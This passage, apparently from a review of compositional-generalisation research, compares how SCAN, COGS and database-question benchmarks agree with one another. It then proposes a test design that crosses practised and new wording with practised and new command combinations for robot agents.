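If a score on one grammar measured a general ability to combine words, different tests of that ability should rank models in a similar order. Sun, Williams and Hupkes compared tests based on SCAN, COGS and two collections of questions to databases, GeoQuery and Spider. Some pairs of tests hardly agree at all:

| Test | Compared with | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, longer outputs | SCAN, "turn left" | 0.25 |
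| SCAN, longer outputs | SCAN, "jump" | 0.22 |
| SCAN, a maximum-divergence split | SCAN, "turn left" | 0.02 |
| SCAN, longer outputs | COGS, longer examples | 0.01 |
| SCAN, longer outputs | Spider, longer examples | 0.01 |

These pairs come from the lower end of the table, so they are not a representative sample of all the comparisons. They still show that two tests of new combinations do not always measure the same thing. The last two rows are the strongest evidence of this, because in each row both tests withhold longer examples and only the language differs.

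Researchers who use command grammars can reply that they meant to isolate causes, as in a laboratory experiment, and not to forecast how a system will perform elsewhere. The "jump" split was useful because it showed that a network could learn a word and still fail to use it in new sentences, whether or not that predicts its score on database questions. The experiments on robots support this reply. Zhang and colleagues could build ReGuide because their tests changed one thing at a time, and Yin and Zhang could locate the fault in VLA-Adapter because they changed the wording while keeping the scene and the task fixed.

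The reply is convincing for an agent trained from scratch, but it needs qualifying for a pretrained one. A researcher can isolate a cause only by controlling everything else the agent has learned, and a grammar cannot control what a model learned from web text. It can still control the demonstrations or the invented words. The weak agreement between the real and random-string versions of "turn left" is another reason for care, because a cause found with one vocabulary may matter less with another. Repeating the experiment with a second set of words takes little work when a program generates the commands.

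A researcher who does want to know about ordinary speech can treat wording as one more slot in the grammar. Each command gets several phrasings, and the researcher withholds some phrasings as well as some combinations. For the tomato grid, the design looks like this:

| | Practised wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| **Practised combination** | "grasp green cup" | "pick up the green mug" |
| **New combination** | "grasp red cup" | "pick up the red mug" |

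Pouplin and colleagues' new goals belong in the bottom right cell, so the fall in their comparison network's score has two possible explanations. A researcher can separate them by testing all four cells. Suppose an agent scores 98% in the top left cell, 70% with only new wording and 60% with only a new combination. If the two difficulties are independent, it should score about 60 × 70 / 98, or 43%, with both. A much lower score would mean that unfamiliar wording makes new combinations harder than the separate scores predict, and a test with fixed wording would then overestimate how well the agent handles new requests from people.
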